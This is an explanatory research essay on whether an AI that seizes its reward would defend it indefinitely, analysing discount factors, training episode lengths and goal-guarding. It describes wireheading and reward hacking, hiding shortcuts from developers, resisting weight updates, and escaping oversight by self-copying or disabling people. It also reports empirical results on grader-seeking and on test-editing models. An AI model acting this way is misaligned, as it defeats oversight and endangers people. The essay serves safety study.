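# Time horizon, discounting and whether an AI that controls its own reward would defend it indefinitely

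## Reward, episodes and two predictions about an AI that controls its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having a process outside the system score what it does, then adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward. Developers now train language models this way, after a first stage of learning from text, and the scores come from human raters, other models or automatic tests. An old worry is that a capable system might get high scores by interfering with the scoring process instead of doing the task. It is less clear what such a system would do next. It might have all it wants and stop acting, or it might spend the rest of its existence making sure that nobody takes the high score away. The outcome depends a good deal on how far into the future the system cares about reward.

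### Reward, return and horizon

Reward is the number itself. In the small grid world that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use as their running case, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Training seldom looks at one reward alone. It works with the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

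G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

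In many tasks the sum also has an end, because the task is divided into episodes. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both parties. For questions about time horizon, an episode is the set of actions that share a reward in training, which may be more or less than one transcript. If a developer scores a model on the combined result of five conversations, those conversations form a single episode.

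Discounting has no such sharp cutoff, so practitioners speak of an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which carry most of the weight. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which hold about 63% of the total weight. The rest is spread over all later steps, with less on each one. The horizon in clock time depends on how long a step lasts. In Murphy's example, steps last a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, so the horizon is two seconds. One can also read 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, since that risk reduces the expected value of future rewards by the same factor.

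Wireheading means taking control of the mechanism that delivers reward instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Everitt and colleagues describe a possible machine version. Some editions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

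Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, deliberately produced a mild case of wireheading by letting two small language models grade their own answers and using the grades as the reward. On a summarisation task, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Part of this gap was ordinary overconfidence. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward, compared with about 0.92 when they were the reward.

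### Quiescence and indefinite defence

If a much more capable system took over its reward mechanism and set the reward to its maximum, one prediction is quiescence, meaning that the system would take no further action to protect what it has. The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* describes a superintelligent agent that would increment its own reward counter in a loop, lose interest in everything else and so "brick" itself. On this view, the agent acted in the outside world only to raise its reward, so it has no reason to keep acting once the reward is at its maximum. The rats seem to fit this prediction, since according to Everitt and colleagues they forgot to eat and sleep.

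The opposite prediction is indefinite defence, in which the system never has reason to stop protecting its reward. The intuition is that a high reward could still drop, since people might switch the machine off or repair the reward mechanism, or a disk might fail. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a human-level AI that wants its operators to press a reward button. He expects it to seize the button and wipe out humanity, if it can, so that nobody can turn the button off. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a related argument about goals that look easy to satisfy, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* sets out. An agent that wants only ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, still gains more from checking that there really are ten than from stopping. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have also argued for a version of the defence prediction,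 as have Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an early formal treatment. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power, and adds a "delusion box", meaning any device that lets the agent alter its own inputs before they reach it. The agent sets the box to output the maximum reward for ever. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they work through, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always receives zero. The optimal agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward is equivalent to surviving. They support this with an argument about a special case, and expect it to hold more widely "under reasonable circumstances". They also point out that, unlike humans using drugs,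 their agent keeps its ability to reason and to take in information about the world. That weakens the comparison with the rats, which neglected what would have kept them alive to press the button.

In both predictions the AI stops doing its task, but they differ on what it means for reward to be at its maximum. Reward per step has a ceiling, and an agent that has reached it can't get more per step. But the agent can stay at the ceiling for more steps by guarding the reward mechanism, and the number of steps has no obvious limit. The quiescence argument therefore holds if the agent cares only about its reward now or very soon, and fails if it gives significant weight to its reward next year. The notes in the summary of Bostrom's chapter include a similar point, that short time horizons should make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable.

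Evidence that a system will seize its reward when it can is poor evidence that it will guard that reward afterwards. Africa and Ting prove a lemma about wireheading, modelled as an action that yields a reward of 1 at once, where honest work yields at most some smaller amount r_task. Wireheading beats working by at least 1 − r_task for every discount factor from 0 up to (but excluding) 1, so even a completely myopic agent would do it. But the lemma assumes that the action is always available, so the agent has nothing to defend. It also assumes that wireheading takes one step. An agent that had to work for a week to reach the reward mechanism, with no extra reward on the way, would need a horizon of about a week.

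Ring and Orseau's result leaves the same gap. Their agent adds up reward over the next m steps, where m is constant. This window moves forward with the present, so it never runs out. The agent is therefore a survival agent, but its objective only covers surviving the next m steps. With m = 10, it would refuse a precaution that reduces its reward now and has no benefit until step eleven.

### Does a trained AI value reward at all?

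Both predictions concern a reward-seeker, meaning an AI that values reward, or its grader's approval, as an end in itself. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward need not produce a reward-seeker. In Turner's account, reward is a tool that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", shaping how the agent thinks without necessarily making it want reward.

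Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were probably those for recognising rubbish, grabbing it and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot may work out that the button drives its training. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, given that thoughts about the button never led to a press. A robot that has come to care about tidy floors even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing it.

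Turner thinks the obvious reply, that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that aim at it, proves too much. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly do not aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever goes along with reward in training. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red things.

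Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, a family of training methods that includes the widely used algorithm PPO. He concedes that if an agent already thinks about reward while earning it, training can strengthen those thoughts, and that training across many unlike tasks might favour them, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary motive. He also grants that AIXI would "wirehead forever", but denies that trained systems resemble AIXI. He had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That gap now looks important because a language model's pretraining text covers graders and test suites, so the thoughts that the rubbish robot lacked are available before the model receives any reward.

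In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an attempt to measure whether real models have gone down this path. This is hard to measure because a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by changing what the model believes. The researchers take two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code (list comprehensions, say) and users prefer another (for-loops). The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then write code,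 and the researchers compare how often each uses list comprehensions. If the copy that believes the grader prefers list comprehensions uses them more than the other copy does, despite believing that users prefer for-loops, the model is sensitive to graders.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (snapshots taken during training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The differences in influence among the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late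 checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit unit tests after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it with rewards for passing them. On short Python tasks, this version's average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap for Kimi K2.5, a second model given the same kind of training, rose only from 2 to 15 points.

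This is decent evidence that reward-seeking is more than a theorist's assumption, though the upward trend comes from a single training run and was weaker on some of the evaluations. It does not show that the models value reward for its own sake. A model counts as reward-seeking in the study if its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, which includes a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. The study also does not measure time horizon. The tasks are mostly short, and a model that cares only about its grade for the current episode would choose the same coding style as one that cares about every grade it will ever get. Those two models might behave very differently after taking control of their reward.

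### A numerical example

A small example makes that difference measurable. An AI has seized its reward mechanism and now gets 1 unit of reward per hour. Each hour it has a 1 in 10,000 chance, called the hazard rate, of losing the reward for good because an engineer notices or the hardware fails. If it does nothing, it keeps the reward for 10,000 hours on average, or about 14 months. It can take one action, once, that removes the hazard completely, such as copying itself to machines that nobody else controls or disabling the people who could intervene. The action has a probability p of failing, in which case the AI immediately loses all future reward. The largest p that the AI would accept, p_max, measures how strongly it is driven to defend its reward.

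Let w_k be the weight that the AI gives to reward k hours from now. If it does nothing, it still has its reward at that point with probability 0.9999^k. If it acts, it has its reward at every hour with probability 1 − p. Setting the two totals equal gives

p_max = 1 − (w_0 + 0.9999w_1 + 0.9999²w_2 + ...) / (w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + ...)

In words, p_max is the chance that the hazard will have struck by a given hour, averaged over the hours the AI counts, with more heavily weighted hours counting for more. That chance is 0.24% after a day, 58% after a year and 99.98% after ten years. An AI that counts nothing beyond the first day will not accept a p above a quarter of one per cent, while one that spreads its weight evenly over centuries will accept almost any gamble. The size of the reward cancels out: an AI that gets a million units an hour has the same p_max as one that gets a single unit. (The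 formula needs the weights to have a finite sum, which they lack for an AI that counts every future hour equally.)

The AI's behaviour also depends on the actions available to it. An AI with a p_max of 5% will not defend itself if every way of doing so carries a 20% risk of ruin, while a very powerful AI with a p_max of one in a million may still defend its reward if doing so is nearly free of risk. Real precautions also seldom remove a hazard completely. An AI that has cut its hazard to one in a million per hour faces the same choice again with a smaller p_max. It will defend its reward indefinitely only if there is always a further action whose risk is below its current p_max.

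## Finding the period over which training adds up reward

The weights w_k in the numerical example describe what an AI cares about, which nobody can observe directly, but training gives a first estimate. Training credits each action with only some of the rewards that follow it. If a model weighted rewards in exactly the same way, which it may not, a developer could write down its weights. To work them out, the developer would need to know which actions share a reward, how much training discounts later rewards, and whether anything outside the training loop favours models for effects that the loop does not count.

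### Which actions share a reward

An episode isn't necessarily a single transcript, meaning the continuous text of one session. One reward can cover several transcripts, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that parts of a single transcript can also receive separate rewards.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to build a small online shop. The model works for an hour and a half before it fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). It then writes a summary and continues in a new transcript for another hour and a half. It also hands the payment code to a sub-agent, another copy of the model with its own transcript. A grader runs the finished shop through a test suite, and training applies the score to every building action in all three transcripts. At the end of the second transcript, the developer also asks the model to list any shortcuts it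 took, and a different grader scores that answer for honesty.

This set-up has three transcripts and two episodes. One episode is the building work, which lasts three hours and runs across all three transcripts. The other is the answer about shortcuts, which lasts about a minute and shares a transcript with half of the building work. For the model's first action, training counts effects up to three hours later, but not the effect on the honesty score. So training doesn't push the model to build the shop in a way that makes the later answer look good. If the developer instead added the two scores and applied the total to every action, the episodes would merge, and hiding the traces of a shortcut early on could raise the total by improving the honesty score at the end.

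Training across transcripts is already in use. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that summarises its own work whenever it runs out of room for more text, often several times on a hard task. Training applies the final reward to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produced in the whole chain, including the summaries. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar training with sub-agents at Alibaba. Each attempt's score is compared with those of other attempts at the same task, and the result is applied to every transcript selected from that attempt, whether it came from the main agent or a sub-agent.

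Other researchers are dividing transcripts up, because a single score at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps helped. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) splits each attempt at milestones and gives credit for partial progress within each segment, so that a late failure counts less heavily against a good early step. On long household tasks in a text simulator, its agent succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a standard method. Such a scheme could shorten the horizon, since an action might get most of its credit from its own segment, but it need not. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) also rewards segments, but designs the rewards to be unbiased, so that they speed up learning without steering it towards a worse policy.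 Finding the horizon therefore requires checking whether an early action still gains from success in later segments.

### How much later rewards count

Some tasks have no natural end. For example, a program that controls the cooling of a building gets a reward at every step for as long as it runs. Its developer might train it with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. Those 100 steps are always counted from the present, so the window moves forward as the program runs.

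Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode. Redwood Research calls this standard practice and notes that the return at every step then equals that reward. In effect, reward has a weight of 1 up to the end of the episode and 0 after it. The endpoint is fixed, so the horizon shrinks as the episode goes on. An action three hours before the end has a horizon of three hours, and one a minute before the end has a horizon of a minute.

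A discount that works for the cooling program would be useless here if it applied to each token. Over an episode of 700,000 tokens, γ = 0.99 would multiply the credit for the first token by about 10^−3055. Even γ = 0.99999 would reduce that credit to less than a thousandth of its undiscounted value.

Developers can still make a language model prefer to finish early. Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, although each extra unit adds less to the penalty than the one before. But every action in the episode shares the resulting score, so a bug that surfaces in the third hour still counts in full against the action that caused it in the first hour.

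A γ below 1 need not express what the developer wants. According to the guide to training environments from Prolific, a company that sells data for AI training, problems with an infinite horizon become mathematically unstable without a discount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an endless undiscounted sum may have no finite value, while at γ = 0.99 the sum can't exceed 100. Discounting also reduces noise. If every reward carries independent random error of the same size, the error in a sum of 10,000 rewards is 100 times that of a single reward without discounting, and about 7 times at γ = 0.99.

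The same developer will probably judge the finished agent by its total undiscounted score. If they train agents at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and keep the one that does best over a year of cooling, they are selecting for a longer period than γ implies.

### The labelled episode and the incentivised one

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that engineers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after a particular action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. Its length depends on how long after the action consequences still influenced the updates to the model, so it can't be longer than training itself. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no incentivised episode can exceed six months, because nothing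 that happens after 1 July affects any update.

What people call an episode can be shorter or longer than the period over which training adds up reward. In pretraining, for example, developers score a language model on each next token, but as Carlsmith notes, this training also favours computation at one token that helps to predict later ones. Calling each token an episode would therefore make the episode too short.

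In Carlsmith's main example, each day is an episode, and an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that plain policy gradients favour taking, even though an agent that gives every day ends up with far more reward.

The reason is that the gift of 10 arrives before today's agent acts, whatever it then does. The gift strengthens giving when the agent happens to give and taking when it happens to take. These effects cancel on average, so only the extra unit for taking shifts the agent's policy. They cancel only if, for a fixed policy, yesterday's choice doesn't help predict today's.

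Expected long-term results can also affect rewards within a short episode. For example, a manager might reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise profits in ten years. Carlsmith does not count those ten years as part of the incentivised episode, because the later profits themselves have not influenced the rewards. The profits would have an influence if the manager came back in ten years and revised the rewards to fit them. Even without such revisions, the model might well learn to care about profits in ten years. MONA, a method for keeping training myopic, also relies on an overseer's forecasts.

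### Selection outside the training loop

Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, trains them as they play, and then keeps the agent that does best in the last game. An agent could gain by sacrificing reward in earlier games to do better in the last one, even if the training algorithm treats each game separately.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop of this kind can undo myopic training. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a unit more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers the reward at the next step by a full unit. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers used a policy gradient method with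 γ = 0 to train agents that each had a single adjustable number, which set the chance of defecting. As the argument about cancellation predicts, these agents almost always learned to defect.

The researchers then added population-based training. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-scoring fifth of a population with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. Scores came from the last step of each interval. The agents' own training was still myopic, but large populations with short intervals now often learned to cooperate. The same pattern appeared in a similar test with a simple prediction task, where predictors made worse predictions to make later ones easier.

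A longer horizon explains only part of this, because cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step and the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the agents'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be in a good position and score well.

They checked the two explanations separately. An outer loop that used its own policy gradient method to add up reward over the whole interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the longer view caused the cooperation. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. The researchers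 had started it in the cooperative state and given it one invented memory of a defection that had turned out badly. Without that kind of start, it always defected.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with 10 agents and an interval of one step.

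It did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations, in which articles changed what users liked and which users came back. Recommenders trained with population-based training, using 20 learners, became more accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that an agent must be fairly competent to exploit this kind of opportunity.

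These are toy systems, so the results show what can happen but not how often. They show that setting γ = 0 in the code is not enough to establish that training is myopic. Most language-model developers have a weak outer loop, since they compare versions of a model and release the ones they like. Carlsmith thinks that selection by researchers trying out different methods is usually weak enough to ignore compared with gradient descent.

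### How long episodes are now

*QwenGyre* reports the longest episodes among recent published accounts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues train on software projects in which one attempt can last hours, include hundreds of exchanges with the environment and process about a million tokens. Episodes for their largest model, Qwen 3.8, had 700,000 tokens each. An attempt that runs out of time still counts as an episode, because the grader scores the partial result. Composer 2 can make hundreds of tool calls on a long task.

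Research agents seem to have shorter episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports training with a context of 128,000 tokens and more than 75 rounds of tool use, which it describes as substantially longer than in earlier work on agents that search through text and images. By contrast, MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (4 December 2026) reports reinforcement learning with a context window of a million tokens.

The context window no longer limits how long a training episode can be. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train an agent to carry on from a compressed history when it fills its window before finishing the task. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush report learning from attempts much longer than the window. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and found growing interest in longer tasks. The largest American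 laboratories publish less about their training, and their episodes may be longer than any of these.

Even episodes of several hours are well short of the one-day horizon in the numerical example, where the AI accepts no risk above a quarter of one per cent to protect its reward. A model that cared about exactly the period its training counted would accept no more risk than that.

Training on real users could in principle link these episodes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Such training has no fixed end, so the upper limit on the incentivised episode's length in calendar time keeps growing. But the episodes themselves remain short. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, though the team expects responses to take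 several hours as agents take on longer tasks.

This account doesn't describe any reward that today's edits share with next week's. But next week the model may have to work on code it edited today, much as in Carlsmith's example of the daily gift. A policy gradient method should largely ignore that connection, but an outer loop might not. Cursor tests each new version on a fixed set of tasks before release, and those tests can't reward any effect on future users. It has also compared versions on live traffic, partly by whether the agent's edits stayed in the codebase, which may take longer than an hour to become clear. If developers chose versions on that measure, they would be selecting for effects beyond the episode. The selection would be weak, because a new version every five hours allows fewer than five choices a day, while Krueger and colleagues replaced a fifth of up to 1,000 agents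 at every interval.

Cursor's model Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Its rate of edits would have fallen sharply if the team had not changed the reward. If a single reward had covered both the question and the edit that eventually followed, Composer would probably have gained less by putting off the edit.

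Training several agents together can add participants to an episode without making it longer. If a main agent and its sub-agents work in parallel for three hours and share a score, they are all part of one three-hour episode. If each agent has its own score, each has its own episode. Training several agents together is no longer limited to large companies. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial on training agents to communicate, includes an example that costs about $50 to run.

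### Steps and clock time

A training step is one update of the model's weights, and the number of steps is a poor guide to how far ahead the model learns to look. Over 48 training steps, Qwen 3.8 improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building whole software projects. Each step used a batch of finished attempts, some of which may have taken hours, and waiting for a batch can take far longer than the update. An episode can also continue through an update. Cursor can change a model's weights in the middle of an attempt, so successive versions of the model may produce different parts of one episode.

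The discount factor γ applies once per action, and actions vary enormously in length. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 actions. That is two seconds if each action is one token and the model writes 50 tokens a second, an hour and 40 minutes if each action is a tool call that takes a minute, and more than three months if the agent makes one decision a day.

Carlsmith discusses a further complication, which is that simulations can run faster or slower than real time. Training can also pause for a weekend, and a user can take an hour to reply to a message that the model wrote in seconds. If an agent manages a simulated warehouse for a month while ten minutes pass in the real world, its incentivised episode lasts ten minutes, because Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time. But the agent may have learned to plan a month ahead.

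## Finding the period the trained model cares about

Training adjusts a model's behaviour only in the situations it meets during training, and models with very different time horizons can behave identically in all of them. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how an AI could come to look beyond its training episodes, describes an AI that collects stamps and gets a reward each evening for that day's total. The AI might come to want as many stamps as possible today, or as many as possible ever. If it never has a chance to give up stamps today for more tomorrow, both versions earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between them.

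The difference would matter a lot once the AI controlled its reward. In the numerical example, an AI that counts only the next three hours of reward would accept a risk of ruin of about 1 in 10,000 to remove the hazard, while one that weights every hour of the next year equally would accept a risk of about 1 in 3.

### What a reward-seeker might care about

Redwood Research places reward-seekers in a wider family it calls fitness-seekers, which are AIs that want whatever leads training or developers to keep their behaviour, or something very close to it. Redwood Research finds them plausible because each has one simple goal that works in every training task. A schemer, an AI that performs well in training to gain power later, also has a single goal, but it needs an extra reasoning step to connect good performance now with that goal. That reasoning may fade if it never changes what the AI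 does in training.

The coding agent that builds an online shop, for example, works for three hours towards one score, then gets a separate score for honestly listing its shortcuts. An on-episode reward-seeker would take any shortcut that the tests miss and then admit it, because by then the building work is over and only honesty can raise its score.

A beyond-episode reward-seeker also cares about reward in other episodes, such as those of all copies with the same weights. It might hide the shortcut, because admitting it could lead the developers to fix the tests, and later copies would then get less reward. The AI gives up some reward on the current answer by hiding it.

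Redwood Research also describes an AI that cares only about the return on the action it is taking now. With one score at the end, every building action has the same return, so this AI builds the same shop as the on-episode reward-seeker. The two behave differently if some quirk of training gives actions in one episode different incentives, for example by limiting how strongly an update can reinforce any one of them. They could also behave differently after seizing the reward process, because an AI that cares only about its current action has no selfish reason to share the reward with the earlier actions that put it in control.

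A deployment influence seeker wants to be the model that does the work in deployment, and would give up reward to achieve that. It would answer the question about shortcuts in whichever way made developers more likely to keep it. In the central cases, it cares about influence for as long as the selection or deployment lasts, which could be months but not decades.

Even a model that cares only about "reward on this episode" can have a long time horizon. Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, imagines a model that wants the number recording its reward never to change. Even if the episode lasted only an hour, the model would have a reason to guard the database holding that number for as long as it exists. Carlsmith therefore advises caution about editing the rewards of past episodes, because this could teach a model to care about later edits.

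Redwood Research treats these types as idealised cases and expects real motives to be mixtures with blurred boundaries.

### Why the horizon might be longer than the episode

Carlsmith points out in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may learn to want each problem solved, and may still want this after the five minutes are up. *Non-myopia stories* argues that training may favour simpler goals, and "maximise stamps" is simpler to specify than "maximise stamps until 11:59 tonight". This argument seems weaker for reward than for stamps or solved problems, because the reward a model receives in training is usually already tied to one attempt at one task.

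Carlsmith thinks the mismatch between a model's own units of time and calendar time also makes longer horizons more likely. An assistant might learn that it has a budget of 100 clicks or keystrokes per task. That budget might always run out within minutes in training, but it could last for weeks with real users who take days to reply.

A model could also develop a long horizon late, when it first tries to make sense of a jumble of impulses and decides what it "really" wants. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this possibility, because many people who reflect on their values still choose short-term goals. He also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the very long term expect every reflective mind to agree with them.

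Byrnes and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much protection a short training horizon offers, in a 2025 exchange under one of Byrnes's posts. In the post, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on outward behaviour will produce AIs that scheme, because punishing theft looks the same as punishing getting caught. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what AIs can do, but he adds that a set-up meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too.

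Shah replied that even ordinary training bases its rewards on what the AI did over some bounded time T. The AI should therefore want to seek power by stealth only if doing so benefits it within T, and T is currently small. Byrnes expects T to grow. He also thinks no such limit would apply to the brain-like AI that concerns him most, because people can picture a plan that takes decades and find its results attractive. He gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Shah agreed that long-term desires could arise by accident, but thought this supported only the claim "this might happen", not "this is doomed". Byrnes accepted that and edited the post to make the point secondary. Another reader suggested that T could easily reach one or ten years, long enough for power-seeking to be worthwhile.

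Shah's limit is about what training rewards, and Byrnes's example is about what a mind can want once it can imagine distant results, so both could be right. Current language models can describe a 30-year plan, so the limit protects developers only if the models don't also learn to care how such plans turn out.

Reward-seekers might also acquire a longer horizon if they think of all their copies as themselves, as two AI safety researchers argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Training text usually refers to an AI by a single name, as though all its conversations involved one entity. Some developers then train a consistent character into the model, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude aims at a stable identity shared across instances. If the model learns this identity before most of its reinforcement learning and then starts to want reward for "itself", it may want reward for every copy.

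The researchers cite a transcript in which a model was asked for a prompt that would detect reward hacking and reasoned about how to weaken it subtly, even though the detector would not have affected that episode. They call this weak evidence because the model had been specially built to exhibit reward hacking. They also mention, as evidence for a narrower self, that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending.

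A later experiment suggests that models don't identify with their copies by default. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models that another deployment existed with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,200 short dialogues stating that the model is its weights. The dialogues contained no preferences or value judgements, but after this training 70% of answers identified the copy as "me". When Hao and Ho instead taught the models that they were one running process, 0% of answers did.

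After the weights version of the training, the models also rejected a proposal to replace their parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. But they became more willing to be shut down if an identical copy took over, approving this 74% of the time, up from 47%.

None of these scenarios involved reward, and a model could care about a copy's reward without believing the copy is itself. Before any fine-tuning, the models approved 15% of proposals to make an unneeded copy of their own deployment, and none of the proposals to copy an unrelated deployment. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and that developers can't assume it starts out broad.

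### How a longer horizon could survive training

A beyond-episode motive has to arise and then survive training, and it could survive simply because training never tests it. If each attempt at a task runs in isolation, the model never has a chance to give up some of its own reward to increase a copy's, so the motive never lowers the model's reward. The two researchers think that much current training is like this.

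The motive could also survive through goal-guarding, in which a model does what training rewards so that training does not change its goals. A goal-guarding version of the coding agent would admit its shortcuts now, accepting some loss to later copies, so that it could keep its motive and act on it when that is safe. To do so, it must understand how training would change it, plan around that, and carry out the plan reliably. Reward-seekers may find this easier because they already pay close attention to how developers score them.

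Training might even lengthen a model's horizon because goal-guarding increases its reward. In the version that *Non-myopia stories* takes from Evan Hubinger, the stamp collector has come to want only blue stamps and loses reward by passing up others. If its horizon grew, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training and pursue blue stamps later, so its reward would rise.

Carlsmith doubts this mainly because training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to raise reward, and a slightly longer horizon may not be long enough to make goal-guarding worthwhile. He compares it to trying to turn a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by making tiny changes to his synapses. He doesn't rule it out, because training often finds unexpected routes through very large spaces of possible models.

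*Non-myopia stories* gives four routes to behaviour aimed at results beyond the episode, besides simplicity and the advantage of goal-guarding. A language model might imitate a person with long-term plans. An outer loop might select for longer horizons, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A model might learn to pursue distant results because an overseer scores it on forecasts of those results, as with the manager who rewards expected profits. A model with only short-term goals might also trade with other agents, which would change its behaviour but not its goals. One reader ranked simplicity as the most likely of the six routes and trade as the least likely. The post's author found that ordering reasonable, but neither had data to support it.

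### Why the horizon might stay within the episode

Training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever doing so lowers its reward. If Carlsmith's mathematics model spent its five minutes writing to ask the world to solve the problem this century, it would get no credit. Even harmless thoughts about later episodes use up time. Where developers penalise long outputs, as Cursor does, those thoughts lower the score directly.

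The losses grow when episodes affect each other. A model that hides a copy's shortcuts loses reward because it was dishonest. If several copies work on the same code and are scored separately, a copy that stops to help another falls behind on its own part. A model that tries to make future tasks easier by leaving notes or tampering with a grader uses up actions and risks a penalty from a monitor, even if it succeeds.

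These temptations make goal-guarding harder for a beyond-episode reward-seeker than for a paperclip maximiser. The paperclip maximiser gains nothing by pursuing its goal during training, so it can wait. The reward-seeker may have many chances to help a copy by giving up a little of its own reward, and each time it takes one, training weakens the motive that led it to help.

The motive may also be easy to change, because on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers both pursue reward and differ only in whose reward they count. Training might only narrow what the model counts as itself, and results from Hao and Ho suggest this could take little effort. An equally small change could widen it again, even after deployment.

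A beyond-episode reward-seeker might not resist an update to its weights. If it cares about all its copies, but only about what happens to them in the next hour, it has no reason to give anything up today to prevent an update that takes effect tomorrow. Goal-guarding requires both a long horizon in calendar time and a broad idea of self.

Developers can add to the pressure by offering the model trades. Carlsmith suggests giving a model that has learned to collect gold coins a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and training it not to choose the later ones. He is optimistic about this only for models that don't yet understand that they are in training. A model that understands this might turn down the later coins to keep training from removing its desire for them.

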